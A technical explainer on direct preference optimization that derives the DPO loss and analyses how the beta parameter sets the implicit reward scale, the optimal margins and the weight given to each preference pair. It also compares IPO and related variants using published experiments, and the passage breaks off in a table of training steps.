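# Direct preference optimization as a Bayesian-style objective: how beta scales the implicit reward and weights each training example

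## Preference pairs, the reference model and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label for which one a person or a judging model preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. A parameter, beta, sets how strong a preference a given change in probability represents.

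Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way to train a model on preferences. DPO is still widely used. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes DPO and its relatives as a regular part of leading models' training. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report applying DPO to Swiss open models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning.

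### Preference pairs and log-probabilities

A preference pair contains a prompt x, a chosen response y_w (w for winner) and a rejected response y_l (l for loser). In the original recipe, developers sample two responses from the model they are about to train and ask people which is better. Many current datasets use no human labellers. For one Apertus dataset, Xu and colleagues drew responses from a pool of 24 models and had a large language model score each one for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. They took the highest-scoring response to each prompt as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, which gave 245,898 pairs. In either case, standard DPO uses only which response was preferred, not by how much.

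A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product is tiny for anything longer than a phrase, so practitioners work with its natural logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. If each of twenty tokens has a probability of 0.135, each contributes about −2, and the response has a log-probability of about −40 nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit. The model in training is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, when it is treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It is written pi_theta, where theta stands for the model's adjustable weights.

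DPO uses the change in a response's log-probability since training began. The raw log-probability is a poor guide to quality because it falls with every added token and every unusual word. The starting point is the reference model, pi_ref, a frozen model normally produced by supervised fine-tuning. For a dialogue dataset that came without such a model, Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the chosen responses alone. The policy begins as an exact copy of pi_ref, so log[pi_theta(y|x)/pi_ref(y|x)] is initially zero for every response. It becomes positive for responses that training makes more probable and negative for those it makes less probable.

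### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from pairs, one needs an assumption about how preferences arise. DPO takes over the one that RLHF normally uses, a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It rests on the logistic function,

sigma(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

which converts log-odds into a probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.1. Going the other way, log-odds of 0 give a probability of 0.5, log-odds of 1 give 0.73 and log-odds of 2 give 0.88. The function is symmetric in the sense that sigma(−z) = 1 − sigma(z).

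The Bradley–Terry model supposes that every response has a reward r(x,y), a number on a common scale, and that the probability of preferring one response to another is

p(y_1 preferred to y_2) = sigma(r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2))

The reward difference is therefore the log-odds of the preference. If two responses differ in reward by 0.5, labellers pick the better one about 62 times in 100, so under the model some labels will favour the worse one by chance. Log-odds also add across comparisons, so if A beats B and B beats C with log-odds of 1 each, A must beat C with log-odds of 2. The model cannot fit a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

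The probability that a labeller prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore leaves these probabilities unchanged, and the derivation of DPO relies on this.

### The two-stage route and the KL penalty

RLHF turns preference pairs into a trained policy in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, which is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. They choose the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. In the second stage, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy towards higher scores. A penalty for departing from the reference model keeps the policy's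 responses similar to the text on which the reward model is accurate, and prevents the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers. This process requires several models and continual generation of new text, and Rafailov and colleagues describe it as complex and often unstable.

The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

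KL(pi || pi_ref) = the average of log[pi(y|x)/pi_ref(y|x)] over responses y drawn from pi

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two distributions would give a different figure. RLHF uses the order in this example, which averages the log probability ratio over the policy's own responses.

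### Deriving the loss

The second stage of RLHF maximises expected reward minus beta times this divergence. Since both terms are averages over responses drawn from the policy, they combine into one. With E_pi for such an average, the KL-penalised objective for a prompt x is to maximise

E_pi[ r(x,y) − beta log(pi(y|x)/pi_ref(y|x)) ]

Dividing by −beta turns this into an equivalent problem, which is to minimise

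E_pi[ log(pi(y|x)/pi_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/beta ]

The next move is to fold the reward into the reference model. Multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(r(x,y)/beta), then divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

pi_r(y|x) = pi_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/beta) / Z(x)

Z(x) = the sum of pi_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/beta) over all responses y

In terms of this new distribution, the quantity to minimise is KL(pi || pi_r) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy equals pi_r, so pi_r is the exact solution. It is the reference model reweighted towards responses with high reward, which resembles a Bayesian prior updated by evidence.

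For example, suppose there are only two possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their rewards are 0 and 1, and beta is 0.5. The multipliers are then exp(0) = 1 and exp(2) = 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.80 and 1.48, which add up to Z = 2.28. Dividing each product by Z gives the best policy's probabilities, 0.35 and 0.65.

For a real language model nobody can carry out that sum. The Apertus models have a text vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, which allows more than 10^102 different strings of just twenty tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got around the obstacle by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

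r(x,y) = beta log[pi_r(y|x)/pi_ref(y|x)] + beta log Z(x)

In the small example, the second response has a first term of 0.59 and the first response has one of −0.41. The Z term adds 0.41 to each, which recovers the rewards of 1 and 0. Z(x) depends on the prompt and is the same for every response to it. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels:

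r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = beta log[pi_r(y_w|x)/pi_ref(y_w|x)] − beta log[pi_r(y_l|x)/pi_ref(y_l|x)]

What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can read off the two models. The last step is to put the trainable policy pi_theta where pi_r stands and to choose its weights by maximum likelihood, that is, to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Define the log-ratio margin

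h = log[pi_theta(y_w|x)/pi_ref(y_w|x)] − log[pi_theta(y_l|x)/pi_ref(y_l|x)]

and the DPO loss for one pair is

loss = −log sigma(beta h)

Training minimises the average loss over the dataset. The implicit reward of a response is beta log[pi_theta(y|x)/pi_ref(y|x)]. The reward margin, beta h, is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, where h itself contains no beta. The predicted preference probability, p = sigma(beta h), is the probability that the model assigns to the label in the data.

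Rafailov and colleagues prove that limiting rewards to this form loses nothing of consequence compared with a separate reward model, provided that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. If reward functions are grouped so that members of a group differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, exactly one member of each group has the form of an implicit reward. All members of a group predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. Lambert remarks that people often overlook that DPO fits a reward model, and that the policy is that reward model.

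The proof concerns what the formula can represent, and does not guarantee that DPO and RLHF will produce the same model from a finite set of pairs, since RLHF also scores new responses outside the dataset. The first experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, favoured DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, Rafailov and colleagues measured a win rate of about 61% against human-written summaries, compared with 57% for PPO. Several later comparisons that Lambert reviews put reinforcement learning slightly ahead. Online DPO was one response. It samples new responses from the current policy during training and has a judge or reward model rank them. *Ministral 3* (2026), the report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, reports that this variant improved significantly on training with fixed pairs. The loss keeps its form, but the separate judge or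 reward model brings back some of the complexity that DPO had removed.

### A worked example

The loss for a pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each response under each model. Suppose they have the following values and beta is 0.1, the default in the original experiments.

| Response | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −42 | +2 | +0.2 |
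| Rejected | −50 | −47 | −3 | −0.3 |

Training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 nats and lowered that of the rejected response by 3 nats, so h = 2 − (−3) = 5. The reward margin is beta × h = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and p = sigma(0.5) = 0.62. The loss is −log(0.62), or 0.47. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so every pair had h = 0, p = 0.5 and a loss of log 2, or 0.69.

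The calculation takes a few lines of code. Because the reference model never changes, its two log-probabilities for each pair can be computed in a single pass over the dataset before training. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory.

A pair is misranked when its reward margin is negative, which can happen even if the policy is more likely to produce the chosen response than the rejected one. In this example, the reference model already favoured the chosen response by 5 nats (−42 against −47), and DPO counts only how the policy changes that lead. If the policy's log-probabilities were −44 and −47, the chosen response would still be more probable by 3 nats, but its lead would have shrunk by 2, so h would be −2 and p would be 0.45. The margin can also be positive while the chosen response is still less probable, if that response starts far behind and training closes only part of the gap.

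A low loss also doesn't imply that the chosen response has become more probable. If the policy's log-probabilities were −45 for the chosen response and −55 for the rejected one, the chosen response would have lost 3 nats and the rejected one 8, but the margin would still be 5 and the loss still 0.47. Lambert describes this pattern, in which both probabilities fall and the rejected response's falls further, as common in practice. He notes one proposed explanation, that the lost probability goes to responses that appear nowhere in the training pairs.

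## What beta controls

Beta appears in the DPO loss only once, as the multiplier of the log-ratio margin h, but it affects how far the best policy is from the reference model, how fast the predicted preference probability rises with h, and how large the gradient is. Practitioners often say that a smaller beta means a stronger update, which is true in the sense that the policy that minimises the loss is further from the reference model. However, a smaller beta also makes the first gradient step smaller.

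### Price, slope and gradient factor

In the KL-penalised objective, beta is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference model. In the earlier example with two responses, a beta of 0.5 raised the probability of the rewarded response from 0.2 to 0.65, a divergence of 0.47 nats. With a beta of 1, the best policy raises it only to 0.40, a divergence of 0.11 nats. With a beta of 0.1, the probability exceeds 0.999 and the divergence is 1.61 nats.

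In the preference model p = sigma(beta h), beta sets how steeply the preference probability p rises with the margin h. A margin of one nat raises p from 0.5 to 0.525 when beta is 0.1, and to 0.62 when beta is 0.5. When beta is small, the policy's probabilities have to change a great deal to represent a modest preference.

Beta also multiplies the gradient. The derivative of −log sigma(beta h) with respect to h is −beta(1 − p), so the gradient for one pair is

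−beta(1 − p) × [∇ log pi_theta(y_w|x) − ∇ log pi_theta(y_l|x)]

where ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to the model's weights. The reference model's terms drop out because it is frozen. The factor 1 − p comes to differ between pairs as training proceeds, while beta is common to all of them. At the start p is 0.5 everywhere, so every pair has the weight beta/2.

### The optimum and the first step

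Suppose that labellers prefer the chosen response with true probability q. Over many labels, the average loss for the pair is

−q log sigma(beta h) − (1 − q) log sigma(−beta h)

and its derivative with respect to h is beta(p − q). The loss is lowest where p = q, which gives the best margin

h* = logit(q)/beta, where logit(q) = log[q/(1 − q)]

For q = 0.75, the odds are 3 to 1 and the logit is 1.10, so h* is 11.0 nats at a beta of 0.1 and 2.2 nats at 0.5. The ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's must therefore rise by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000, at the smaller beta and by a factor of 3^2 = 9 at the larger.

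The first step, by contrast, is smaller when beta is smaller. At h = 0, the average gradient has a size of beta(q − 0.5), which is 0.025 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.125 at 0.5. The gradient at 0.1 is therefore a fifth as large, while the optimum is five times as far away. If plain gradient descent adjusts h directly with a learning rate of 1, the run at 0.5 has the larger h for about the first hundred steps. By then it has almost reached its optimum of 2.2 nats, and the run at 0.1 overtakes it. Covering a given fraction of the distance to the optimum takes 25 times as many steps at 0.1 as at 0.5, because the number of steps is proportional to 1/beta².

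Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close relative rather than plain gradient descent. For each weight, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If every gradient is five times smaller, the numerator and denominator both shrink fivefold and the step stays the same. The factor of beta that multiplies every gradient therefore largely cancels. It still affects the step through the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator and through gradient clipping, which caps the size of a gradient before Adam receives it. It also matters when developers add another term to the loss, such as the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses, because beta does not scale that term.

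Adam does not cancel the effect of beta on 1 − p. With beta at 0.5, p soon moves away from one half, and pairs the model has already learned lose weight. With beta at 0.1, 1 − p stays near one half for much longer. Under Adam, the two runs therefore start at about the same pace, which the learning rate sets, but the run with the smaller beta moves further from the reference model. Lambert recalls that DPO caught on only after practitioners discovered that it needs surprisingly low learning rates.

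### The unit of reward

A beta of 0.1 is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. Multiplying both the reward and beta by ten multiplies the KL-penalised objective by ten, so the same policy maximises it. The optimal policy depends on the reward and beta only through the ratio r/beta.

In DPO, the Bradley–Terry model sets the unit of reward by equating a reward difference of 1 with log-odds of 1. This amounts to assuming that labellers perceive each reward with a random error, and that the difference between two errors follows the standard logistic distribution, which has a standard deviation of about 1.8 reward units. Assuming half as much noise would give p = sigma(2 × reward difference), and a beta of 0.05 would then produce exactly the same loss as DPO with a beta of 0.1. Preference labels alone therefore cannot separate labeller noise from the strength of the penalty for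 diverging from the reference model.

Beta cannot be recovered from the finished policy either. In *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) adapt DPO's implicit reward to rankings from automatic checks and describe beta as setting the scale of the scores. They also show that any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, whatever the positive value of beta. Doubling beta after training therefore doubles both the implicit rewards and the penalty on divergence, and the policy remains optimal.

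In theory, developers cannot use the likelihood of the labels to choose beta, because a policy that is free to reach its optimum predicts p = q and attains the same loss at any beta. They have to use some other measure, such as how often a judge prefers the trained model's responses.

### Labels that always agree

The formula h* = logit(q)/beta has no finite value when q is 1. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) based their objection to DPO on this case in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If one response always wins, its log-odds are infinite, and they remain infinite when divided by beta. The optimal policy therefore gives the losing response a probability of zero, however heavily beta penalizes divergence from the reference policy.

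This is the normal case in preference data, because most pairs carry a single label. Even when labellers would choose the better response only 80% of the time, one label makes the observed frequency 1 or 0. RLHF has the same optimum in principle. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it is less affected because developers regularise their reward models, which underfit the labels and so never produce infinite rewards. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection, though they acknowledge that early stopping can still restrain it.

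The restraint on the margin h depends on beta. With q = 1 and plain gradient descent on h at a learning rate of 1, a run with a beta of 0.1 reaches p = 0.9 after about 1,000 steps, at a margin of 22 nats, and p = 0.99 after about 10,000 steps, at 46 nats. With a beta of 0.5, p reaches the same values after about 40 and 400 steps, at margins of 4.4 and 9.2 nats. The optimal margin is infinite in both cases, but if training stops at a given loss, the margin is five times larger with the smaller beta.

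Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the objection on a problem with three possible responses and one label for each pair, where the labels formed a consistent ranking. They trained for 18,000 steps with Adam and repeated each setting with ten random seeds. DPO converged to the top-ranked response at every beta they tried. The test is demanding because a run of that length on three labels removes early stopping, and Adam offsets much of the gradient shrinkage that would slow plain gradient descent. A language model also shares its weights across pairs. If similar prompts carry conflicting labels, it may be unable to fit all of them, and q is then effectively below 1. It can still fit many of them, so the objection is weaker for language models but still applies.

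### A squared loss with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a remedy called identity preference optimisation (IPO). Under the Bradley–Terry model, DPO amounts to maximising the average log-odds of beating an alternative response, minus the KL penalty. Because log-odds have no upper limit, IPO replaces their average with the average probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. IPO also does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption.

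To obtain a loss for recorded pairs, they count each pair in both orders. In the order that agrees with the label, the margin should be 1/beta, and in the reverse order it should be 0. The average of the two squared errors is

½[(h − 1/beta)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2 beta))² + a constant

so the loss pulls h towards 1/(2 beta), which is 5 nats at a beta of 0.1 and 1 nat at 0.5. When labels disagree, the best margin is (2q − 1)/(2 beta). The table compares it with DPO's, in nats.

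| True probability q | DPO, beta 0.1 | DPO, beta 0.5 | IPO, beta 0.1 | IPO, beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 22.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 9.2 | 4.9 | 0.98 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 5.0 | 1.0 |

IPO multiplies each pair's gradient direction by a weight of 1/beta − 2h. This weight decreases linearly as h increases, reaching zero at the target and turning negative beyond it, so IPO reduces h for a pair that has overshot. DPO's weight stays positive at every finite margin. Because IPO's weight starts at 1/beta, a smaller beta makes its first gradient larger, whereas in DPO a smaller beta makes the first gradient smaller.

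That last property depends on notation, which varies enough to mislead anyone comparing experiments. The published paper by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues puts an extra factor of beta in front of the loss. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) moves beta inside the square and uses a target of ½. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) also moves beta inside the square, but uses a target of 1.

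| Form of the loss | Target for h | Weight at h = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (h − 1/(2 beta))² | 1/(2 beta) | 1/beta |
| beta (h − 1/(2 beta))² | 1/(2 beta) | 1 |
| (beta h − ½)² | 1/(2 beta) | beta |
| (beta h − 1)² | 1/beta | 2 beta |

Adam largely cancels the differences in the last column. The doubled target in the bottom row remains, so IPO at a beta of 0.1 in that notation aims for 10 nats instead of 5. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (2025) writes the target itself as tau, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use for the weight on the divergence penalty. A larger tau therefore means weaker regularisation in the 2025 paper but stronger regularisation in the original.

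A finite target has its own drawback, because it is the same for all pairs, whatever the reference model's initial ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2 beta) nats, a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still assign the rejected response a higher probability. At a beta of 0.1, this threshold is 5 nats.

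*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO controls the gap between two log-ratios, not the policy's distance from the reference model. As in DPO, the probabilities of both responses can fall together without changing the loss.

For a simple class of policies, beta in IPO scales the learned coefficients without changing their proportions. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) considers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, up to normalisation. For these policies, the IPO solution is an ordinary linear regression solution multiplied by 1/(2 beta), so halving beta doubles every coefficient. Large language models are not linear in this way, but the result gives a baseline for interpreting experiments that vary beta.

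### What happens when developers vary beta

The DPO paper reports an early sweep of beta, in which Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier both labeled the pairs and scored the results. They ran DPO at betas of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, as part of 22 runs across all methods, and measured reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO used the classifier's true scores. The labels always agreed with the classifier, a case that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider dangerous. But the comparison pools checkpoints from throughout training, so it includes policies that were, in effect, stopped early. It shows that DPO can trade divergence for reward efficiently, but it does not identify a best beta.

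Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, looked for one. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one based on Mistral and the other, Tulu 2, based on Llama 2. Each model made three passes over 64,000 response pairs that GPT-4 had scored, and they kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own and the score is corrected for answer length. They also measured how often the implicit reward and the policy's raw probability each ranked the better response in a held-out pair first.

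| Beta | Mistral: score | Mistral: reward accuracy | Mistral: policy accuracy | Tulu 2: score | Tulu 2: reward accuracy | Tulu 2: policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 8.50 | 0.500 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 0.718 | 0.495 | 9.38 | 0.773 | 0.462 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 0.744 | 0.513 | 9.96 | 0.778 | 0.483 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 0.746 | 0.544 | 10.46 | 0.766 | 0.536 |
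| 0.01 | 16.25 | 0.751 | 0.605 | 7.86 | 0.758 | 0.605 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 0.766 | 0.704 | degenerate | 0.750 | 0.680 |

Mistral scored best at a beta of 0.01 and Tulu 2 at 0.02, well below the 0.1 that earlier projects had used for the same models. Performance dropped quickly below those values, and at 0.005 the Tulu model's output degenerated. Mistral's scores do not rise steadily as beta falls from 0.1 to 0.01, so differences of about a point may be noise.

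The accuracies fit the argument about scale. As beta fell twentyfold, the implicit reward's accuracy changed by less than 0.05 for Mistral and less than 0.03 for Tulu 2, while the policy's raw accuracy rose by about 0.2 in both. A smaller beta leaves the learned preferences mostly unchanged but produces larger changes in probability, which more often overturn the reference model's ranking. Liu and colleagues found that the changes concentrate on a small share of tokens, and they suspect these extreme token probabilities cause the degeneration.

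Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured the divergence directly. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts, with seven values of beta for each of three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. GPT-4 judged the results against the summaries in the dataset. Lower betas led to higher final divergence under all three losses, and the win rate first rose with divergence and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they could fit this hump with the formula that earlier work had found for RLHF,

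win rate = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest was more resistant.

Training time also mattered. Most of the runs with low betas did best in the first quarter of the epoch, then got worse as their divergence kept growing. The KL distance therefore depended partly on when training stopped, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues would expect. Lambert writes that beta fixes this distance in DPO because training steps directly towards the optimum that beta defines, but that describes only the distance at the optimum. Beta still visibly affected the final divergence in these runs, so Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' finding that it makes no difference in a three-response problem does not carry over to a single epoch of language-model training.

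At the same beta, IPO generally ended at a lower divergence than DPO, as its inventors intended, even though its target is doubled in this study's notation. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline with IPO. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* also reports an advantage for the squared loss on a summarisation task. Neither result settles whether IPO or DPO is better for current models, which are far larger and train on different data.

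Rafailov and colleagues give another reason why a higher beta cannot guarantee safety. Preference pairs cover a tiny share of all possible responses, so many policies minimise the same loss. Suppose there are three possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and the data contain two labels, one for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is lowest whenever the policy makes A and B equally likely, whether it gives them a probability of 0.5 each or gives them 0.01 each and puts the remaining 0.98 on C, a response that no labeller has seen. Both policies have the same loss at any beta, because h is zero in both.

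They also found that, among models of equal size, win rates had almost no relation to either the loss or the accuracy of the implicit reward. Liu and colleagues chose the checkpoints in their sweep by lowest validation loss, so a different selection rule might have favoured a different beta.

More recent work has not produced an agreed value for beta. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares DPO with several variants at betas of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. It plots performance against divergence and treats a hump-shaped curve as the common pattern. Results on that dataset need some caution, because Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, could not reproduce the DPO baselines for it with the official code. With another implementation, their results varied widely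 between runs and DPO failed to beat the model it started from.

The best beta probably also depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies a policy that maximises a learned reward within a fixed KL budget. As the budget increases, true reward first grows with its square root, then eventually falls. Since the learned reward comes from a finite number of comparisons, the paper argues that the turning point must depend on that number, and examines how the budget should grow with it. A beta tuned on 64,000 pairs may therefore be wrong for 6,000 pairs of the same kind.

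### Separate coefficients for the policy and the reference

DPO applies beta to the reference model's log-probabilities as well as the policy's. The computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, proposes two coefficients instead:

loss = −log sigma( beta log[pi_theta(y_w)/pi_theta(y_l)] − gamma log[pi_ref(y_w)/pi_ref(y_l)] )

Ordinary DPO is the case gamma = beta. Cho separates them because two reference models can rank all responses identically and differ only in how sharply their probabilities separate those responses. If one model's probabilities are the squares of the other's, rescaled to sum to one, the log-ratio between any two responses' probabilities doubles. DPO keeps the reference model's sharpness unchanged, and gamma would let developers correct it.

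The optimum shows what each coefficient does. Setting the predicted probability equal to q gives

log[pi_theta(y_w)/pi_theta(y_l)] = logit(q)/beta + (gamma/beta) log[pi_ref(y_w)/pi_ref(y_l)]

Beta still determines how far the labels move the policy, and gamma/beta determines how much of the reference model's preference the policy keeps. If the reference model favours the chosen response by 5 nats, q is 0.75 and beta is 0.1, DPO's best policy favours that response by 16 nats. The margin falls to 13.5 nats if gamma is half of beta, and to 11 nats if gamma is zero.

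Cho also claims that the policy learns almost nothing at the start of DPO because it begins as a copy of the reference model. He derives this from a simplified hinge loss, which is zero whenever beta times the policy's log-ratio is at least gamma times the reference's. When beta equals gamma, a copy of the reference model meets that condition exactly, so the loss starts at its minimum.

Cho then wrongly extends the conclusion to the original loss, which he describes as very close to zero at the start. The logistic loss actually starts at log 2, and every pair starts with weight beta/2, half the maximum. Cho's version doesn't learn at the start because its condition includes no positive margin beyond the reference model's own, not because it uses a hinge. SLiC also uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − beta h), but it reaches zero only when the reward margin is at least 1. It therefore starts at 1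 with the full weight beta, and it performed much like DPO in the experiments of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues.

His related claim, that DPO learns mainly from pairs the reference model already ranks correctly, holds only when gamma exceeds beta. With a beta of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.2, a pair starts with a weight of 0.062 if the chosen response's log-probability under the reference model is 5 nats higher than the rejected response's, and 0.038 if it is 5 nats lower. With gamma at zero, the two weights are swapped. In ordinary DPO, where gamma equals beta, both are 0.05.

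Setting gamma = 0 removes the reference model from the loss. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), a widely used method, does this, and also divides each log-probability by the response's length and adds a constant margin. Çağatan and Akgün show that SimPO without those two additions solves a different reinforcement learning problem, in which beta scales a reward for randomness in the policy's responses instead of a penalty for distance from a reference.

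They tested that objective with reinforcement learning on newly generated summaries, again with Pythia models. At a learning rate where KL-penalised training stayed stable, all three model sizes over-optimised, whatever the weight on randomness. At a lower rate, the 1-billion-parameter model improved, but it did about as well with that weight set to zero. These were single runs, though, and SimPO itself works well on fixed pairs. Çağatan and Akgün suspect that the data and the constant margin partly replace the reference model in that setting. Liu and colleagues compared objectives with and without the reference model on fixed pairs. After they tuned beta, none of the alternatives they tried beat DPO.

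## How DPO weights each pair

Gradient descent on the DPO loss raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The weight beta(1 − p) scales each pair's contribution to the gradient and depends on how the policy currently ranks the two responses.

### From the loss to the weight

The weight follows from the chain rule. Write z = beta h for the reward margin, so that p = sigma(z). The derivative of sigma(z) is sigma(z)(1 − sigma(z)), so the derivative of the loss, −log sigma(z), with respect to z is −(1 − p). The derivative of z with respect to h is beta, so the gradient of the loss is −beta(1 − p) times the gradient of h, which supplies the direction. The main text of the original paper is the better reference for checking this, because in the appendix Rafailov and colleagues swap the two implicit rewards and print p where 1 − p belongs. That version would give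 the most weight to the pairs the model has already learned.

The term 1 − p equals sigma(−beta h), the model's probability for the opposite label. The same term appears in logistic regression, where the gradient for one observation is the residual (the label minus the predicted probability) times the observation's features. In DPO the label is always 1, because the dataset lists the preferred response first, so the residual is 1 − p. The gradient of h takes the place of the features, but unlike ordinary features, it changes as the language model trains.

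A response that appears in several pairs receives a mixture of these residuals. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that one gradient step changes the response's implicit reward in proportion to its true win rate against its competitors in the data minus the model's predicted win rate. If a response wins 70% of its comparisons, its probability rises when the model predicts 50% and falls when the model predicts 80%. The formula also multiplies this gap by how often the response appears and by the square of a derivative, and it leaves out any effect that training on one response has on another.

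### How beta separates misranked from learned pairs

The table gives 1 − p for a pair that the model misranks by 10 nats, one whose two responses it scores equally, and one it ranks correctly by 10 nats. The full weight, beta(1 − p), is in brackets.

| Beta | h = −10 | h = 0 | h = +10 | Ratio of first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.525 (0.0053) | 0.5 (0.005) | 0.475 (0.0048) | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 (0.073) | 0.5 (0.05) | 0.269 (0.027) | 2.7 |
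| 0.5 | 0.993 (0.497) | 0.5 (0.25) | 0.007 (0.0033) | 148 |

The ratio in the last column is exp(beta × 10), because sigma(z)/sigma(−z) = exp(z). DPO weights the three pairs almost equally at a beta of 0.01, but gives the correctly ranked pair almost no weight at 0.5.

Most of this contrast comes from the low weight on pairs the model has already learned. Since 1 − p cannot exceed 1, a misranked pair never has more than twice the weight of an undecided one. For correctly ranked pairs, the weight has no positive minimum and shrinks roughly as beta × exp(−beta h) when the margin is large. At a beta of 0.5, pairs with margins of −20 and −40 nats have practically the same weight, while a pair at +20 has about 22,000 times the weight of one at +40. Rafailov and colleagues describe the weighting as a measure of how wrongly the implicit reward orders the responses, which is accurate for small errors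 but not for large ones.

Raising beta has two effects on the weight, since beta multiplies 1 − p and also appears inside it. With h held fixed, the derivative of the weight with respect to beta is

(1 − p)(1 − beta h × p)

For a misranked pair, h is negative, so both factors are positive and increasing beta always increases the weight. For a correctly ranked pair, the derivative is positive only while beta h × p is below 1. It reaches zero at a reward margin of about 1.28, where p is 0.78. A pair at +10 nats has its greatest weight at a beta of 0.128, which is why the fourth column of the table rises and then falls. For a pair at +50 nats, the weight peaks at a beta of 0.026.

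These comparisons hold h fixed, but in a real run a smaller beta lets margins grow larger. Under Adam, the ratios between the pairs' weights matter more than their absolute values.

### One pair during training

All pairs start at h = 0, and a pair can become misranked when updates for other pairs move its probabilities the wrong way. Suppose a pair has reached h = −10 nats this way with a beta of 0.1, and plain gradient descent now adjusts its h directly with a learning rate of 1.

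| Steps (approximate) | h | p | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0.27 | 0.073 |
| 163 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 435 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.027 |
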